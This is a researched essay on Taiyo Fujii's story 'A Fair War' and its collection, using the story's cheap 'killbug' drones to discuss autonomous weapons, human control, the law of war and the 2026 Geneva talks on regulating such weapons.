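# Taiyo Fujii's Kōseiteki Sentō Kihan: stories about autonomous weapons and the rules of war

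## The author, the book and the terms of the debate

*Kōseiteki Sentō Kihan* (公正的戦闘規範) is a collection of five science fiction stories by the Japanese writer Taiyo Fujii. The Tokyo publisher Hayakawa published it in 2017. The title story, known in English as "A Fair War", is set in China in 2024 and is about cheap attack drones, a game, terrorism and a code of combat. According to a summary in the National Diet Library's entry for the book, Zhao Gongzheng, a former soldier who works for a Japanese-affiliated game company in Shanghai, is travelling home to Xinjiang for the Spring Festival when he runs into a "battlefield".

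### Taiyo Fujii

Fujii (born 1971) comes from Amami Ōshima, an island between Kyushu and Okinawa. The magazine Future SF lists stage design, desktop publishing, exhibition graphics and software development among his earlier jobs. He was still a software developer in 2012, when he self-published his first novel, *Gene Mapper*, as a serial e-book in a digital format he had designed. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Fujii Taiyō* mentions a legend that he wrote the book on an iPhone. The Japan Times reported in 2015 that it had sold more than 10,000 copies. Those sales led Hayakawa to approach him, and it published an expanded version in 2013.

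His next novel, *Orbital Cloud* (2014), is about terrorists who turn a swarm of drones in Earth orbit into a weapon. It won both of Japan's main science fiction prizes. The Big Sky Library's page *Taiyo Fujii* dates the Nihon SF Taisho, which professional science fiction writers award, to 2014, and the Seiun, which fans vote on, to 2015. Fujii then chaired the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers of Japan from 2015 to 2018. He won a second Seiun in 2022.

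The SF Encyclopedia notes two habits in Fujii's work that are relevant to this collection. He prefers writing about technicians and caretakers, who fix the problems caused by other people's systems, to writing about inventors. He also sets his stories in the very near future. *Underground Market* and *Tōkyō no Ko* are each set about five years after their publication, and "A Fair War" is set nine years after its own, at a date that has now passed.

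### From a tribute anthology to a collection

"A Fair War" first appeared in August 2015, in a Hayakawa paperback honouring the novelist Project Itoh. The National Diet Library's entry for *伊藤計劃トリビュート* ("Project Itoh Tribute") lists eight novellas by eight writers across 731 pages, with Fujii's first. He very probably wrote it for this book. That October he contributed a different story to *NOVA+* (also in the National Diet Library), an anthology of new fiction set in the world of the novel that Itoh left unfinished at his death.

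Project Itoh (in Japanese, Itō Keikaku; *keikaku* means "project" or "plan") was the pen name of a writer who remained influential long after his very short career. According to the essay *伊藤計劃葬送* (2025), roughly "A Funeral for Project Itoh", he made his debut in 2007 with *Genocidal Organ*, novelized a *Metal Gear Solid* video game in 2008, finished one more novel of his own, *Harmony*, and died in 2009 at 34. In 2011 Hayakawa's *S-F Magazine* ran a special feature titled "After Project Itoh", which the essay treats as the point when he became a dividing line in the history of Japanese science fiction.

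*Genocidal Organ* takes place after a home-made nuclear bomb has destroyed Sarajevo. Rich countries have responded to terrorism by constantly watching their own citizens, while massacres keep breaking out in poor countries. The narrator, Clavis Shepherd, belongs to an American military unit that assassinates the men responsible for the massacres. His superiors have him treated to dull his feelings, so that he can shoot child soldiers without hesitating. He is hunting John Paul, an American linguist who has found a pattern in language that drives people who hear it to genocide. A counter-terrorist war in which machines do the killing is a natural subject for a writer paying tribute to this book.

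The English version, "A Fair War", followed a year later in *Saiensu Fikushon 2016*, a three-story anthology from Haikasoru, a San Francisco imprint for Japanese science fiction. The other two stories were "Overdrive" by Toh EnJoe, the friend who completed Itoh's last novel, and "Sea Fingers" by Tobi Hirotaka. SciFi Japan announced the digital release for August 16, along with a five-dollar print edition sold only at that summer's World Science Fiction Convention. The publisher advertised "three new stories", though Fujii's was new only in English. In his review, *Saiensu Fikushon 2016 (Haikasoru)*, Samuel Montgomery-Blinn (2017) called Fujii's story "award-worthy" and thought that events had already begun to catch up with it.

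Hayakawa then collected the story with four others in a 335-page paperback, published in August 2017 as number 1290 in its JA series and priced at 740 yen. The publisher billed the book as Fujii's first science fiction collection. Author Wars' bibliography *藤井太洋* lists a Nihon SF Taisho nomination under the book's title.

### What the title means

In the Japanese title, *kōsei* (公正) means fairness, justice or impartiality, and *teki* (的) turns it into an adjective. *Sentō* (戦闘) is combat, and *kihan* (規範) is a norm, standard or code. Together they mean something like "fair combat code". The grammar leaves open whether the fighting or the rules are fair, so "a code of fair combat" and "a fair code of combat" are both good translations.

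The word *kōseiteki* sounds slightly foreign in Japanese, where the usual adjective would be *kōsei na* and adding *teki* to this noun is unusual. In Chinese, 公正的 is the everyday way to write "fair", and a Chinese reader could understand the whole title with little trouble. The hero's given name, Gongzheng, is also written 公正. Since the Chinese particle 的 marks possession as well as description, the title can be read as "Gongzheng's code of combat". In a story about a Chinese soldier, the pun looks deliberate, though this is an inference from the characters alone.

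"A Fair War" keeps none of this, and it also changes what is being called fair. Combat is only the fighting, while war also includes the reasons for it. Philosophers have long judged the conduct of a war separately from those reasons. Soldiers can obey every rule in a war that their government had no right to start, and soldiers with a good cause can commit atrocities. A code of fair combat covers only conduct, but a fair war, taken at face value, would also have to be right in its causes, which is a far more ambitious claim.

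The English title gains something from the word "fair". The standard phrase in philosophy is "just war", and English speakers more often use "fair" of games, where it means that both sides play by the same rules and each has a chance. *Kōsei* covers both justice and this sporting sense of fairness, which is useful in a story whose hero works for a game company. It is a real question whether the sporting sense has any place in war.

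### The five stories

The National Diet Library says the book contains five stories and names the first three. The other two are the ones Author Wars dates to 2017.

| Japanese title | In English | First publication |
|---|---|---|
| コラボレーション | "Collaboration" | *S-F Magazine*, 2013 |
| 常夏の夜 | "Night of Endless Summer" (literal) | 2014 |
| 公正的戦闘規範 | "A Fair War" | Project Itoh tribute anthology, August 2015 |
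| 第二内戦 | "The Second Civil War" (literal) | 2017 |
| 軌道の環 | "The Orbital Ring" (literal) | 2017 |

2013 is a better date for "Collaboration" than the 2012 given in some bibliographies, because the SF Encyclopedia links the story to a particular magazine and the earlier date is given without a place of publication. The dates may differ only because Japanese monthlies go on sale before their cover date, so an issue from the start of 2013 would have reached shops in the last weeks of 2012. The last two stories are dated 2017, the year the collection was published, so either could have first appeared in it.

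Only "Collaboration" and the title story have come out in English. Jim Hubbert's translation of "Collaboration" appeared in Lightspeed, an American online magazine, in July 2015 as *Violation of the TrueNet Security Act*. It is about an ageing programmer who works a night shift approving the shutdown of abandoned internet programs. Fujii told Robyn Lupo, in the magazine's *Author Spotlight*, that the story shares its background with *Gene Mapper*. In both, a closed and verified network called TrueNet has replaced the internet.

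### Drones, autonomous weapons and the rules of war

A drone is an uncrewed vehicle, usually an aircraft, steered by a person or by software. It need not be an autonomous weapon, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. A small quadcopter that a farmer uses to photograph crops is a drone. In writing about war, the word tends to have a narrower meaning. Yotetsu Tonaki (2018), who translated the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou's *A Theory of the Drone* into Japanese, introduces it as a book about uncrewed military aircraft, chiefly American ones, and the ethical and psychological problems of killing from a distance.

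An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area after launch until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source. Its operators choose the area and the kind of target, but not the specific radar it hits.

A remotely piloted drone need not be an autonomous weapon, however much automation it has on board. The crew of the Reaper, the US Air Force's large armed drone, may sit on another continent. The pilot flies the aircraft over a satellite link and releases the missile, while a second operator works the camera and keeps a laser on the target. Software steadies the aircraft and can hold it on a course, but a person picks out the particular truck or building before anything is fired at it. Some autonomous weapons are not drones at all, such as the deck-mounted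 Phalanx gun on American warships, which in its automatic mode detects incoming missiles and shoots at them with no one pulling a trigger.

Specialists often use the word "autonomous" loosely too. SLDinfo's *Lessons from the Drone Wars* (2026) introduces a book on recent drone warfare that argues that most systems now sold as autonomous are really automated or collaborative. A drone can fly a programmed route or keep formation with a crewed jet by itself without choosing what to attack.

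Fujii's "killbugs" meet both definitions. In the excerpt on StoryBundle's page for *Saiensu Fikushon 2016*, the narrator's boss says these small flying guns cost about eighty dollars each, and the narrator explains that they carry software that finds and destroys targets "by their own will". A sensor and a rule for matching what it detects would be enough to meet the definition, without any will. The narrator says the Chinese army's combat drones can also find and destroy targets this way, so both the army and the terrorists in the story have autonomous weapons.

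Human control is the requirement that a person who understands the situation makes the decision to use force, or can stop it. A drone operator exercises it when she sees a child walk into the picture and calls off the strike. An officer who approves forty targets in a minute, seeing only a list of coordinates, has very little control because he knows too little about the situation.

The requirement is partly about who answers for a death. Filler (2026) opens *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* with a remark from Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 testimony on radiation safety, that a person can delegate responsibility and still have it. Filler complains that debate about military AI swings between fear of runaway superintelligent machines and confidence that faster processing will turn war into an optimisation problem, and thinks that both distract from a more immediate danger. Fujii's eighty-dollar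 gun fits neither extreme, since it is a crude machine that somebody sent.

The remaining two terms come from the law of war. Distinction is the rule that attacks may be aimed only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. An army may shell a barracks, but not a market to frighten the shoppers. The rule also forbids weapons and methods that nobody can direct at a military target. According to the narrator, the killbugs exist to kill indiscriminately, and one turns up outside a game company's office window. Using them that way breaks the rule, just as it would if a human gunman did the same.

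Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage sought. Flattening a full apartment block to kill one sniper on the roof would fail this test, while destroying a large ammunition depot at night, when the only civilian likely to be near is a watchman, would probably pass. An attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, so a strike that goes wrong may still be lawful, and a reckless one is unlawful even if it happens to harm no civilians. The law gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, so someone has to judge. Much of the argument over autonomous weapons is about whether software could ever make that judgement, or whether a commander can make it before knowing exactly what the weapon will find.

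Proportionality does not mean answering force with equal force, though people often suppose it does. Neither rule requires the two sides to run similar risks. An army breaks neither rule by attacking enemy soldiers from too far away for them to hit back, though few people would call that a fair fight.

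## The title story: cheap attack drones, a game and a code of combat

The ex-soldier Zhao Gongzheng encounters a "battlefield" on his way home to Xinjiang, in China's far north-west, according to the Japanese summary in the National Diet Library's catalogue. The quotation marks are in the original and suggest fighting in an unexpected place. The summary describes the background as a war on terrorism in near-future China. The summary, the English blurbs and Montgomery-Blinn's review do not reveal who fights on the battlefield or how the story ends.

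### The drone at the window

The sample scene on StoryBundle's page takes place in a company office, presumably before the journey. The narrator is an ex-soldier with a Japanese boss, so he is almost certainly Zhao. He sees a killbug outside and dives for the wall beneath the window. Three colleagues, Wen, Jinzhu and Aypasha, do the same. Everyone else stands and stares at them.

He begins to shout "Wodao!", the order to get down, then realises that civilians won't know the military term and tells them to duck. A colleague called Bateer looks out of the window instead. The head of the company, Kuma, arrives for work in a beige suit and a white hat, points a pink tube at the drone and disables it. Bateer panics only after the danger has passed, falling over his chair and taking cover, and Kuma laughs at him.

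The narrator never explains why those three colleagues reacted as fast as he did, but they seem to have served too. Kuma calls him "soldier" and teases him for saying only *shi* ("yes") when he was new. He protests that this was three months ago and that he has adjusted. The morning's events suggest he hasn't, though his army habits would also have kept him alive.

### How a killbug works

ETIS, a group fighting for an independent Xinjiang, sends the killbugs. Each one is a small flying frame built around AK-47 rifle parts from small Tibetan factories, and the narrator remembers that it carries twenty rounds. A killbug costs eighty dollars, which is very cheap even now. The small drones that both armies in Ukraine have turned into flying bombs typically cost several hundred dollars each.

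The savings make the killbug a poor gun. Its powder is too weak to drive a bullet through reinforced concrete, so the space under the windowsill is safe. Its barrel is short and has no rifling, the spiral grooves that spin a bullet and keep it flying straight, so its shots would scatter. That would make it useless to a sniper, but the scatter hardly matters against a crowd, where Kuma says even blind fire kills people. Killbugs can also shoot through windows, and their fuel cells spray ammonia when they crash.

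Fujii gives less detail about how the drone's software finds people. The narrator thinks it might "decide" to fire all its rounds blindly, and nothing in the scene involves recognising a particular person. Montgomery-Blinn introduces facial recognition in his review, when he compares the story with real life. He writes that Fujii's "Killbots" anticipated a reality that had already arrived, in which cheap drones, bombs and facial recognition add up to "directed terrorism".

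This was partly true when he wrote it, in March 2017. Islamic State was dropping grenades on Mosul from shop-bought quadcopters, but people were flying them, and the drones were not recognising faces. His description better fits *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones hunt down chosen individuals. Campaigners against autonomous weapons released it that November.

A drone that recognises faces is a tool for assassination, and its makers need good software and a photograph of the victim. A killbug only has to detect that somebody is there, which is much easier than identifying a particular person. The eighty-dollar price is a little easier to believe for this reason, and because a group that doesn't care whom it kills can tolerate a lot of mistakes.

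People still make the gun, assemble the drone, load it and launch it. Someone must also have brought this one close to the office, because Shanghai is more than 3,000 kilometres from Xinjiang and a machine this small could hardly have flown that far. The software only finds a target and fires. Armies have since moved in the same direction. According to The Straits Times' *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), Ukraine reportedly used AI-guided drones in June to hit supply routes around Mariupol without human intervention.

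Once it is over, Bateer asks whether that was a killbug and whether it was after them. The narrator says yes, but tells him they are safe now. He can't know that it was after them, because whoever launched it may have chosen the building, the district or just a busy city without ever having heard of anyone in the room.

Kuma first takes the drone for a Bingfeng, one of the Chinese army's small combat drones, then corrects himself. If a man who knows both machines can confuse them, a bystander has little chance of telling which side is about to shoot.

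### The game

Montgomery-Blinn describes the story as a novella of drones, terrorism and "augmented reality games". Augmented reality adds computer images to a view of the real world, usually through a phone or glasses. Players often have to walk around real streets, as in *Ingress*, a game Google released in 2012 in which two teams compete to capture local landmarks. A company that runs such a game knows where its players are and may be able to see what their cameras see, both of which would be useful to an army.

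Neither Montgomery-Blinn nor the publisher connects the game's players with real weapons, and no one plays a game in the office scene. Science fiction readers will probably suspect a twist like the one in Orson Scott Card's *Ender's Game* (1985), in which a boy who thinks he is training on a simulator is really commanding a fleet and unknowingly wipes out an alien species. That twist would suit a story with combat drones in the sky and several apparent ex-soldiers on the staff of a game company.

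### Countermeasures and the code

Montgomery-Blinn says that Fujii imagines "some military-grade countermeasures" but that a possible solution lies in "political and social thinking". However, protection from terrorist drones is a household product in the story's version of 2024. The one countermeasure in the office scene is Kuma's tube, which is about the size of a cigar, runs on two AAA batteries and has a label reading *Ying-xiang*, "Bug Fumigant", with instructions for use against killbugs. The name is probably a joke on *wenxiang*, the Chinese word for a mosquito coil, with a fly in place of the mosquito.

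The tube gives off an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that sets up damaging currents in nearby electronics. The narrator is rightly surprised that two AAA batteries are enough to power it. They hold roughly 10,000 joules but release that energy slowly. A pulse needs a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it all at once, and one small enough for the tube would hold perhaps a few joules. Most of that would miss a drone on the far side of a window. It is also odd that the killbug sinks gently, looking for somewhere to land, when Kuma thinks its processor is "probably fried".

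The device is a weak defence even if it works. It burns out after one use, stings the user's bare hand, and helps only if somebody notices the drone in time and has a tube within reach. Kuma happened to walk in with one. ETIS can launch another killbug for eighty dollars, while the people of Shanghai would have to carry fumigant everywhere and keep watching the sky. The scene supports Montgomery-Blinn's view that gadgets won't solve the problem.

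The other half of his reading is harder to test because he doesn't describe the political solution. The title suggests that it is the code of combat, but neither he nor the publisher explains what its rules are, whom it binds or how it is enforced. The publisher's blurb ends with the question of what comes after the age of drones.

The killbugs show what such a code would have to overcome. A rule against killing civilians would add nothing, since the law of war already has one and ETIS ignores it. A ban on the weapon would be hard to enforce because small workshops can make the gun and the other parts are cheap. The Chinese army also has its own autonomous drones, so it could not easily ask its enemies to give theirs up while keeping the Bingfeng.

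Both sides could have political reasons to accept limits, which would fit Montgomery-Blinn's description. ETIS wants a state, so it needs supporters at home and recognition abroad, and it may lose both by shooting office workers. The army might accept limits on its own drones if that made the attacks stop, or if it feared that its enemies would copy whatever it used. These motives are inferences from the situation, and Montgomery-Blinn does not say which of them, if any, Fujii uses.

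### Xinjiang and its minorities

Montgomery-Blinn praises Fujii for "casting a keen eye" over the social and political position of China's ethnic minorities. Xinjiang is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, as well as to Kazakhs, Mongols and many Han Chinese, the country's majority. The hero probably comes from one of the region's Han families, since Zhao is a common Han surname and the Spring Festival is mainly a Han holiday, though people from other groups also use Chinese names.

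His colleagues seem to be ethnically mixed. Aypasha sounds like a Turkic name, and Bateer is the usual Chinese spelling of a Mongolian name meaning "hero", though he doesn't act like one. If Aypasha does come from Xinjiang, then a drone sent in the name of that region's independence nearly killed someone from there, and it could not have told the difference. The scene also distinguishes the separatists from the minorities they say they are fighting for, since people with minority names are among those attacked.

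More awkwardly, Fujii has the gun parts made in factories in Tibet. This brings a second restless region into the plot, and a careless reader could conclude that China's minorities are arming together. The narrator gives no reason for the trade, and the factories may be selling to anyone who pays.

ETIS is fictional. Its initials resemble those of ETIM, the East Turkistan Islamic Movement, which the Chinese government has blamed for attacks, with the "IS" of Islamic State at the end. The story appeared in August 2015. In March 2014, attackers with knives had killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, and the government had blamed separatists from Xinjiang. Fujii imagined what might happen if such attackers got cheap drones.

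In the real Xinjiang, the government began locking up Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in 2017, a million or more by most estimates, and covered the region with checkpoints and cameras. By the Spring Festival of 2024, the state's use of surveillance technology against a minority mattered far more there than any separatist's use of drones. Fujii could not have known this, but it changes how the premise reads today.

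### Reception

Hayakawa evidently thought well of the story, since it named the collection after it. The Japanese summary promotes it as a vivid picture of China's war on terrorism. The English publicity for the anthology doesn't mention China, although the story is about Xinjiang. *Viz Media's Haikasoru Literary Imprint Returns to the World Science Fiction Convention* (Anime News Network, 2016) mentions only "the future of war in an age of drones" and the results of technological innovation.

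The warmest response in English is Montgomery-Blinn's. He compares the story's mixture of city life and military technology to the work of William Gibson and Neal Stephenson, and also to that of Hiroshi Sakurazaka, who wrote the novel on which the film *Edge of Tomorrow* is based, and Liu Cixin, China's best-known science fiction writer. He also hoped to see the story in an annual anthology of the best military science fiction. The writer Jason Sanford, in a blurb for all three stories, recommended them for their action and "cutting-edge ideas". The SF Encyclopedia discusses "Collaboration" at some length but mentions "A Fair War" only as the title of the collection.

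On the reading site StoryGraph, a user called entomonkey gave the anthology three stars and judged Fujii's story the best written of the three, but not "particularly engaging". The review doesn't explain why, but the office scene suggests a possible reason. As soon as the drone is disabled, before anyone has asked who sent it, the narrator takes the tube apart to look at its batteries and Kuma explains what a killbug costs.

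## Would a code of fair combat make war more just?

People who call a fight fair may mean that both sides run comparable risks, that the fighters attack only legitimate targets, or that someone answers for each killing. A weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another. When a Reaper crew in Nevada kills an enemy commander driving alone across a desert, the target is legitimate and the air force knows who fired, but the crew were never in danger. Two militias that bombard each other's towns with unguided rockets run comparable risks, but both break the law of war because they can't expect such a rocket to hit a barracks in a town. A navy can set a modern sea mine to explode only under warships, but if it lays the mine in secret, the mine may sink a lawful target without anyone answering for the deaths.

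The killbug attack in Fujii's story is unfair in three ways. Whoever launched the killbug was out of reach, it flew up to an office full of civilians, and although the narrator can name ETIS, no individual has admitted sending it. A code of combat could correct one of these faults without correcting the others, so whether it would make war more just depends largely on which kind of fairness it restores.

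### The argument behind the code

The title and the situation suggest an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Remote and automated weapons let one side kill without exposing its own fighters, which removes reciprocal risk.
2. When the weaker side cannot reach those fighters, it turns to cheap drones and terror.
3. A code of combat could put the fighters on both sides within each other's reach again.
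4. If it did, the weaker side would attack civilians less.
5. So a code of fair combat would reduce terror.

Only fragments of this argument come from Fujii's text. In the office scene, both sides have autonomous drones, but the narrator doesn't say there that the army's drones drove ETIS to terror, so the causal claim in premise 2 is a reconstruction. Everything after premise 2 is also reconstructed, based on the title and Montgomery-Blinn's remark about a political and social solution.

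Premise 1, that remote weapons protect one side, was true of America's drone wars, since the Taliban could not strike Nevada. It stops being true once both sides have drones, because distance protects a pilot only from an enemy with a shorter reach, and cheap drones have extended everyone's reach. In Ukraine, the crews who fly small attack drones usually work in cellars and dugouts within about 20 kilometres of the front, and each army hunts the other's crews because they do so much damage.

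On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked bombers at Russian air bases, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Its security service had hidden drones under the roofs of wooden cabins and got Russian lorry drivers to carry the cabins close to the bases. The roofs opened by remote control, and 117 drones flew at the parked bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20, of which perhaps ten were destroyed. Kim (2026), in *ドローン戦争* ("Drone War"), prices the drones at 500 dollars each and the damage at seven billion, though the damage figure matches Ukraine's own claim and is probably too high. Kim's account begins with one of the drivers, Mikhail Ryumin, a 55-year-old with a bad back who had heard about the job at a truck stop and seems to have had no idea what he was carrying.

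The raid is also a counterexample to the idea that the weaker side turns to terror (premise 2). Ukraine was outgunned, but it used its cheap drones against bombers that had been launching missiles at its cities. ETIS could likewise have sent its killbugs to a barracks. Terrorism also happens without drones to provoke it. Al-Qaeda attacked New York and Washington weeks before the first American drone strike, and the Kunming attackers of 2014 were not responding to a drone campaign.

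The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that one-sided killing breeds hatred and some of that hatred turns violent. *Hugh Gusterson, Drone*, a review in Logos of a book on remote warfare, reports that 90 per cent of Pakistanis opposed American drone strikes and three quarters considered the United States an enemy. Almost none of those people attacked anyone, but Faisal Shahzad, who tried to blow up a car in Times Square in 2010, gave the strikes as one of his reasons. However, Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), found fewer and less deadly militant attacks in the areas and weeks in which drones struck. Their result covers short-term effects near the strikes, so it can't rule out attacks like Shahzad's elsewhere years later, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from premise 2.

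It is also unclear how a code could restore the risk (premise 3). The army might promise to send soldiers in place of its Bingfeng drones, or to fly the drones from inside the combat zone. No government would do either without getting something large in return, and its enemies would struggle to check that it had complied, because a drone that can fire by itself looks like one that needs a person's permission. In a game, the software prevents players from breaking the rules, which may be why a writer interested in codes of combat would give his hero a job at a game company.

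Even if the code worked and ETIS could reach soldiers, office workers would still be the easier target, because soldiers shoot back. Groups that attack civilians usually hope to frighten a government into concessions or to provoke a crackdown that will bring in recruits, and they can have both aims whether or not they can reach soldiers. Premise 4 therefore holds only for fighters who would rather attack soldiers and can't. There are surely some, but the argument needs most fighters to be like this.

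### Does a soldier have to be in danger?

Reciprocal risk might matter for its own sake, even if restoring it did nothing about terror. Grégoire Chamayou, the philosopher whose *A Theory of the Drone* Tonaki translated, holds this view. Killing is normally murder, but soldiers are exempt. Chamayou thinks each soldier may kill because the other may kill him. If one side loses any real chance of fighting back, that right is mutual in name only, and the killing is closer to hunting than to combat.

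The American legal scholar Paul Kahn had argued along similar lines in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002). Most enemy soldiers have done nothing to deserve death, and many are conscripts. Kahn justifies killing them as a kind of self-defence, which both sides can claim because each threatens the other. A soldier who cannot threaten anyone is therefore hard to distinguish morally from a civilian. Kahn concluded that a force facing no risk should behave more like the police, who may not shoot people merely for belonging to the wrong organisation.

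This argument is partly right, but it would also rule out attacks that the law of war allows, such as bombing sleeping soldiers, who threaten nobody. Chamayou can answer that he objects to wars that are unequal from beginning to end, not to a single unequal raid in a war that both sides are able to fight. But then he needs to say how much inequality is too much. In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days with piloted aircraft and lost nobody in combat. If that campaign was unjust, it is hard to believe that the deaths of a few NATO pilots would have made it more just.

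The American philosopher Bradley Strawser starts from what a state owes its own soldiers. In *Moral Predators* (2010), he argues that it is wrong to order someone to take a potentially lethal risk that achieves nothing. An army with a bomb-disposal robot should send the robot. Likewise, if a strike is justified and a drone can carry it out as well as a crewed aircraft, the commander should use the drone. His argument is consistent with the law of war, which does not require opposing sides to face equal risk.

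Keeping soldiers safe can also protect civilians. A drone crew can watch a man for an hour to find out whether he is carrying a rifle or a shovel, while a frightened soldier at a checkpoint has a few seconds to decide whether to shoot at a car that isn't slowing down. A code that put soldiers back in danger would make the fight fairer in the sporting sense but could easily get more civilians killed.

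However, Strawser's argument depends heavily on its "if". Governments find it easier to order a doubtful strike, or to drift into a war, when none of their own people will be killed. This seems the better argument against riskless war, and it is an objection to the politicians who send the drones. Putting pilots in danger would be a very indirect way to restrain them.

### Why would ETIS keep a code?

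A group that already ignores the ban on killing civilians needs a reason to obey anything stricter, and existing law gives rebels little. In a war between states, an army may not put captured enemy soldiers on trial merely for fighting, but rebels have no such protection. A government can try a captured rebel for murder even if he has only shot at soldiers, so an ETIS fighter who spares the receptionist may get the same sentence as one who doesn't.

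A code of combat could change that by promising prisoner-of-war treatment to fighters who leave civilians alone. That would be a political concession, since governments hate making rebels look like a lawful army, but it would give ETIS something to lose if it attacked civilians. Nothing in the office scene suggests that Fujii's code contains such a bargain.

Since 2000 the Swiss organisation Geneva Call has persuaded dozens of armed groups to sign pledges against anti-personnel mines. Such pledges appeal most to groups that want recognition or have a population to look after. Islamic State, which used films of its atrocities as advertising, would have had no reason to sign one. Fujii can decide which kind of group ETIS is and make its leaders keep their word. His story can therefore show a believable reason for a terrorist to accept limits, but it isn't evidence of how many real terrorists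 have that reason.

### Two cases under the law of war

Suppose an operator loads a man's photograph into a drone, and the drone searches a town and attacks when it finds a matching face. This drone seems best described as an autonomous weapon, because the software picks the person to attack, using a picture the operator supplied. Its makers could disagree by citing *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war. The ICRC's definition leaves out weapons that merely "lock on" to a target chosen beforehand, and the makers could say that the operator chose the target by loading the photograph.

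The simplest threat to distinction is a false match. If the software wrongly matches one stranger in 10,000 and the drone scans 5,000 strangers in a market, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39 per cent. If the wanted man is not in the market, any match is false.

A correct match isn't enough to make an attack lawful either. The law forbids attacking a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender, and the ICRC points out that a soldier putting down his rifle can look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. A civilian who sometimes helps the rebels is a lawful target only while he is taking a direct part in the fighting, and matching his face doesn't show whether he is.

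Proportionality is also hard to judge because the operator doesn't choose the moment of the attack. The ICRC holds that he must therefore assess every possible strike in advance, over the whole area and time in which the weapon is active. He would have to know, for example, that the targeted man won't be on a crowded bus. A very small explosive charge or a short flight over a place with no civilians would make this judgment easier, but an operator who knows that much about the place has little need for face recognition. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law.

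The obvious fix is for the drone to send back pictures and wait for an operator's approval before firing. If the operator has time to look at them and can refuse, a human is in control again and the drone is no longer an autonomous weapon.

Suppose a player steers an armed drone at what she takes for computer-drawn soldiers, and the soldiers are real. Whether or not Fujii uses this twist, it is a hard case for anyone who thinks it is enough that a human fires the weapon. The player selects every target and fires every shot, so the drone isn't an autonomous weapon, but she doesn't understand the situation. She can't weigh civilian lives against military advantage if she thinks the civilians aren't real. She won't call off an attack if a child walks into view, and she might even get points for going ahead.

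The officer who built the game does understand, so the legal duties fall on him. He is in much the same position as a commander who switches on an autonomous weapon, because he doesn't know whom the player will shoot next. He could let the game mark only tanks as targets, or check each shot before the drone fires. If he does neither, he can't ensure that the attacks are lawful, however good the player's aim.

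The officer can still be held responsible for the deaths. Under the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a mistake about the facts can clear the player, since she never meant to kill anyone. But the treaty also applies to a person who commits a crime through somebody else, whether or not that other person is guilty. China has not joined the court, but the principle is a familiar one.

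Civilians who take a direct part in fighting normally lose their protection while they do so, but the ICRC's 2009 guidance on the subject makes an exception for people who are completely unaware of their part in it. Its example is a lorry driver who doesn't know that he is carrying a remote-controlled bomb. That describes Ryumin almost exactly, and the exception would cover the player too. The soldiers her drone is attacking could try to destroy it or the computers that control it, but they would have to treat her as a protected civilian.

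### The talks in Geneva

Governments have been discussing rules for autonomous weapons since 2014, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. A group of experts from the member states, the GGE on LAWS, worked on elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. The draft definition in its *Rolling text* (2025) is close to the usual one and would cover a killbug.

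The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a transcript of the meeting that followed, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report includes a definition, a requirement of human judgement and control, and measures on responsibility. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late cuts. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, thought each state should choose its own form of human control, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. China, whose army flies the Bingfeng in Fujii's story, welcomed the report and asked for a next step that everyone could accept.

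The largest gap concerns people as targets. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC objected that the July draft contained no ban on autonomous weapons that target humans. It proposed banning any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence or carries a target profile that represents a person, which would rule out both the killbug and the drone with the photograph. The ICRC also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and warned that armed groups and terrorists might obtain weapons built to hunt people.

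According to Reuters' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, nobody was known to have used fully autonomous weapons against human targets as of August. Such a ban would therefore come early, when the ICRC thinks bans work best. It points to blinding lasers, which states outlawed before any army had fielded them.

The conference that could have started negotiations ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed formal negotiations. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can stop a decision. Three days later the ICRC's president took the matter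 to the UN Security Council. In the title of her speech, *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026), she insists that no weapon should put fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

A treaty would probably do more to limit the Bingfeng than the killbug, since an army has lawyers, budgets and allies who may ask questions. A ban could still make the killbug's parts harder to buy and discourage states from developing weapons that armed groups would later copy.

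### Two other drone stories

In *Malak*, the Canadian writer Peter Watts builds the law into a combat drone called Azrael, which sorts people into friendly green, neutral blue and hostile red. New software then gives blue people a value, so Azrael must weigh their deaths against the worth of the target, which turns the legal test of proportionality into arithmetic. *International Law and Literature*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, quotes some of the awkward rules that result. A neutral who fires on a friend becomes hostile, but the drone generally ignores a fight among fewer than six neutrals as a domestic matter. Human commanders can also override the software. Watts explained in Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight Peter Watts* that he wanted to avoid the cliché of the rebellious machine, so Azrael works out how to reach ethical goals within its mathematics.

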